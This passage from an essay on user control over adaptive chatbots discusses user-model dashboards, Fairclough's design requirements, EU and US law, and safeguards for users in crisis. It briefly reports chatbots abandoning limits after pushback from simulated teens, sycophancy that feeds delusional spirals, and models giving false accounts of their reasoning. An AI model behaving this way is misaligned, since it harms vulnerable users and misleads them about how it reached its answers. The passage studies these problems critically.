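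The differences are very large. All three groups spent similar shares of their time in the automatic and difficult modes, so an easier task doesn't explain them. The trained students also coped better just after the task changed. In interviews, students in the other groups said they hadn't known why the task kept changing or how to raise their engagement.

However, the group given accurate engagement feedback also got accurate tracking scores, while the false-feedback group got wrong ones. Practicing with accurate scores may partly explain why the first group tracked better. A fairer test would give everyone accurate tracking scores and vary only the engagement feedback. Each group had six people, so the experiment also needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

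False feedback that was off by only one level was believable, but students who received it did no better than those who received none. A chatbot that showed users emotion ratings as unreliable as some that Krzemińska and colleagues measured might therefore teach them something false about themselves.

A system can show users its estimates after a task to avoid interrupting them. Stephens and colleagues describe a NASA system that estimates pilots' states of attention during simulated flights and records the estimates alongside video of the session. In a debriefing afterwards, the instructor shares what they consider appropriate with the trainees. Similarly, an AI tutor could show a student at the end of the week that they had asked for the full solution within a minute on most problems. This would report the student's behavior, which is easier to establish than how they felt.

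Under this form of control, the researchers still chose the target. Students learned to stay at levels 3 and 4 because the system counted those as good. Training people to manage their own state gives them a skill, but an employer could use the same method to train workers to stay at whatever level suited the company.

### Seeing and editing the user model

Chen and colleagues' *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports an early test of a dashboard that shows users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Nineteen people used the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each estimate began as "unknown" and changed as they typed.

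Users could click an arrow to pin an attribute, such as "male," at 100% or 0%. The software then altered the model's activations, as in the steering experiments described earlier, and the chatbot rewrote its answer. To check that the controls worked, Chen and colleagues generated pairs of answers under opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for at least 93% of questions on every attribute.

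After six turns, the model's estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Mistakes were sometimes visible in the answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

People used the controls to explore as well as to correct mistakes. When one user set the socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another user, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile."

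She could get the better answer only by telling the chatbot something false. Pinning the correct gender would have brought back the worse answer, because the editing control changes which group the model puts a user in but not how it treats that group.

Participants still liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 on average and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Five said seeing the chatbot's guesses was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. But one said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Ten connected their trust in the chatbot with how accurately it modeled them, which is a sensible basis for trust.

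Almost all the participants were students or researchers, and each used the dashboard in a single session. They may have been enthusiastic because it was new, and the study can't show whether they would still look at it after a month. The study also covered only lasting or slowly changing attributes. A dashboard for mood would be harder to build, since Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign that their model keeps a running measure of a speaker's mood.

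There is also evidence that explanations can interfere with a demanding task. In half of their sessions, Vogl and colleagues showed the pilots what the automation was doing and why. These displays increased workload, made multitasking harder, and reduced the pilots' understanding of the situation, without significantly increasing trust. The best combination was a plain display with voluntary handovers, so the researchers recommend giving explanations on demand or only in some phases of flight.

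Other research is more favorable to explanations. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, reports that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent. People who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those given a fixed level. These results are compatible with the less favorable ones if an explanation helps someone judge a particular piece of advice but distracts them when they are busy flying. A student has time to read why the tutor chose a problem, so explanations should be less distracting in most chats, as long as they appear only when the student asks.

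Deployed assistants offer a simpler version of this control. ChatGPT, for example, lets users edit its memory summary or turn its memory off. It is unclear how many people do either. Users may largely ignore a control they have, as did the students who reported a high workload but did not press the space bar.

### Fairclough's five requirements

Fairclough ends his argument about machines with an agenda with five requirements for their designers. He had systems that read the brain and body in mind, but the list is a useful test for a chat assistant:

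| Requirement | What a chat assistant can do | What it can't yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Users can switch adaptation off at any time | Stop using stored memories | Stop inferring things from the current chat |
| Users can edit the set of possible adaptations | Follow standing instructions, such as "hints only" | Show a complete list of the ways it adapts |
| Adaptations fit the user's goals and values | Ask about goals and act on the answer | Prove that no other target is influencing it |
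| The system checks that its adaptations are desirable to the user | Ask for the user's opinion at the time and later | Rely on the next message to reveal objections |
| Users understand how the system works | Explain its memory and settings in general | Reliably explain why it gave a particular answer |

The ability to stop a model from inferring a user's state is the most misleading control to claim. Switching off memory removes information from earlier chats, but the model still reads everything in the current one, and it has to infer some things about the user to understand them. If a student writes "I give up on this proof," no setting can stop the model from inferring that the student may be frustrated.

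A user could instead tell the assistant to ignore their mood, but the assistant might fail to, just as the models that Yan and colleagues tested did not reliably ignore demographics when told to. The service should therefore explain that a "memory off" switch stops it from carrying information between chats.

The second requirement is easier to meet in part. Fairclough's systems choose from a list of responses, so a user could remove "play calming music" from it. A chatbot has no such list, because it can vary every word. But developers could offer switches for the adaptations that matter most, such as withholding information after signs of distress or making problems easier.

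Meeting the third depends mainly on the company. An assistant can ask a student with one question whether they want to learn the proof or just finish it, but the answer won't help much if the assistant's training rewards something other than the student's goal.

Chat assistants could fail at the fourth without anyone noticing, because users often keep their dissatisfaction to themselves, as *ThoughtTrace* showed. Occasionally asking users directly would reveal more of it, especially after the exam rather than at the end of a pleasant chat.

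Education, the fifth, helps but has limits. In Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model, warning users about sycophancy made delusional spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is not a good substitute because, as Chen and colleagues note, language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

### What the law requires

European law is strictest about manipulation and reading emotions from the body. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities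 due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

These conditions leave out much of what counts as covert steering here. Pushing a lonely customer towards a slightly more expensive speaker exploits their state, but a court might not consider the harm significant. Encouraging someone to empty their savings would be a much stronger case of significant harm.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. A school's AI tutor could therefore break the law by detecting a student's frustration through a webcam, but probably not by inferring it from the words "I give up." The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion,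 and it lists systems that detect tired pilots as an example of what the definition excludes.

Data protection law gives Europeans some control over the user model itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts automated predictions about someone's health, interests or behavior as profiling. People can ask for a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected, and stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. The GDPR adds protections for fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, which a change in an assistant's tone would rarely have.

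These rights fit a stored memory much better than a pattern of activations. A user can ask a company to delete the note "struggles with proofs." If the same guess existed only in the model's activations while it wrote one reply, it is far less clear what the company would have to hand over or how it would correct the guess.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to all users that they are not talking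 to a person.

Neither law lets people see or edit what a companion has inferred about them. Reminding users that the companion is an AI doesn't show them which of their moods it is responding to, or why. However, California's general privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information that people can request.

### When people can't use the controls

All four kinds of control are hardest to use when people are overloaded or in crisis. Choosing when to get help added to the workload of students who were already doing several tasks. Someone in a panic may not be able to answer a question about what they need, and someone in a manic episode may feel certain that the assistant's caution is the only problem.

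An off switch could also remove a protection when the user needs it. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed more often after simulated teenagers pushed back against a limit. If users could dismiss every safeguard by insisting, the safeguards would mainly protect people who didn't need them. But if users could never override the assistant's judgment, those it had wrongly flagged as distressed would keep getting worse answers, and they might be most of the people it flagged.

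One way to ease this conflict is to let people decide in advance. A person who knows they become reckless when manic could, while well, ask the assistant to slow down any plan to spend a lot of money and to suggest calling a particular friend. The request would have to stay in effect for some time after the person tries to cancel it, perhaps two days. This would respect the person's reflective goals better than obeying their latest message or overruling them based on a guess.

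Most people won't make such plans, so the default settings matter more than the controls. By default, the assistant could at least show when it is being cautious, keep offering ordinary help, and say when it is leaving something out. The nurse asking about medication doses after a bad shift would then know to look elsewhere for the missing information.
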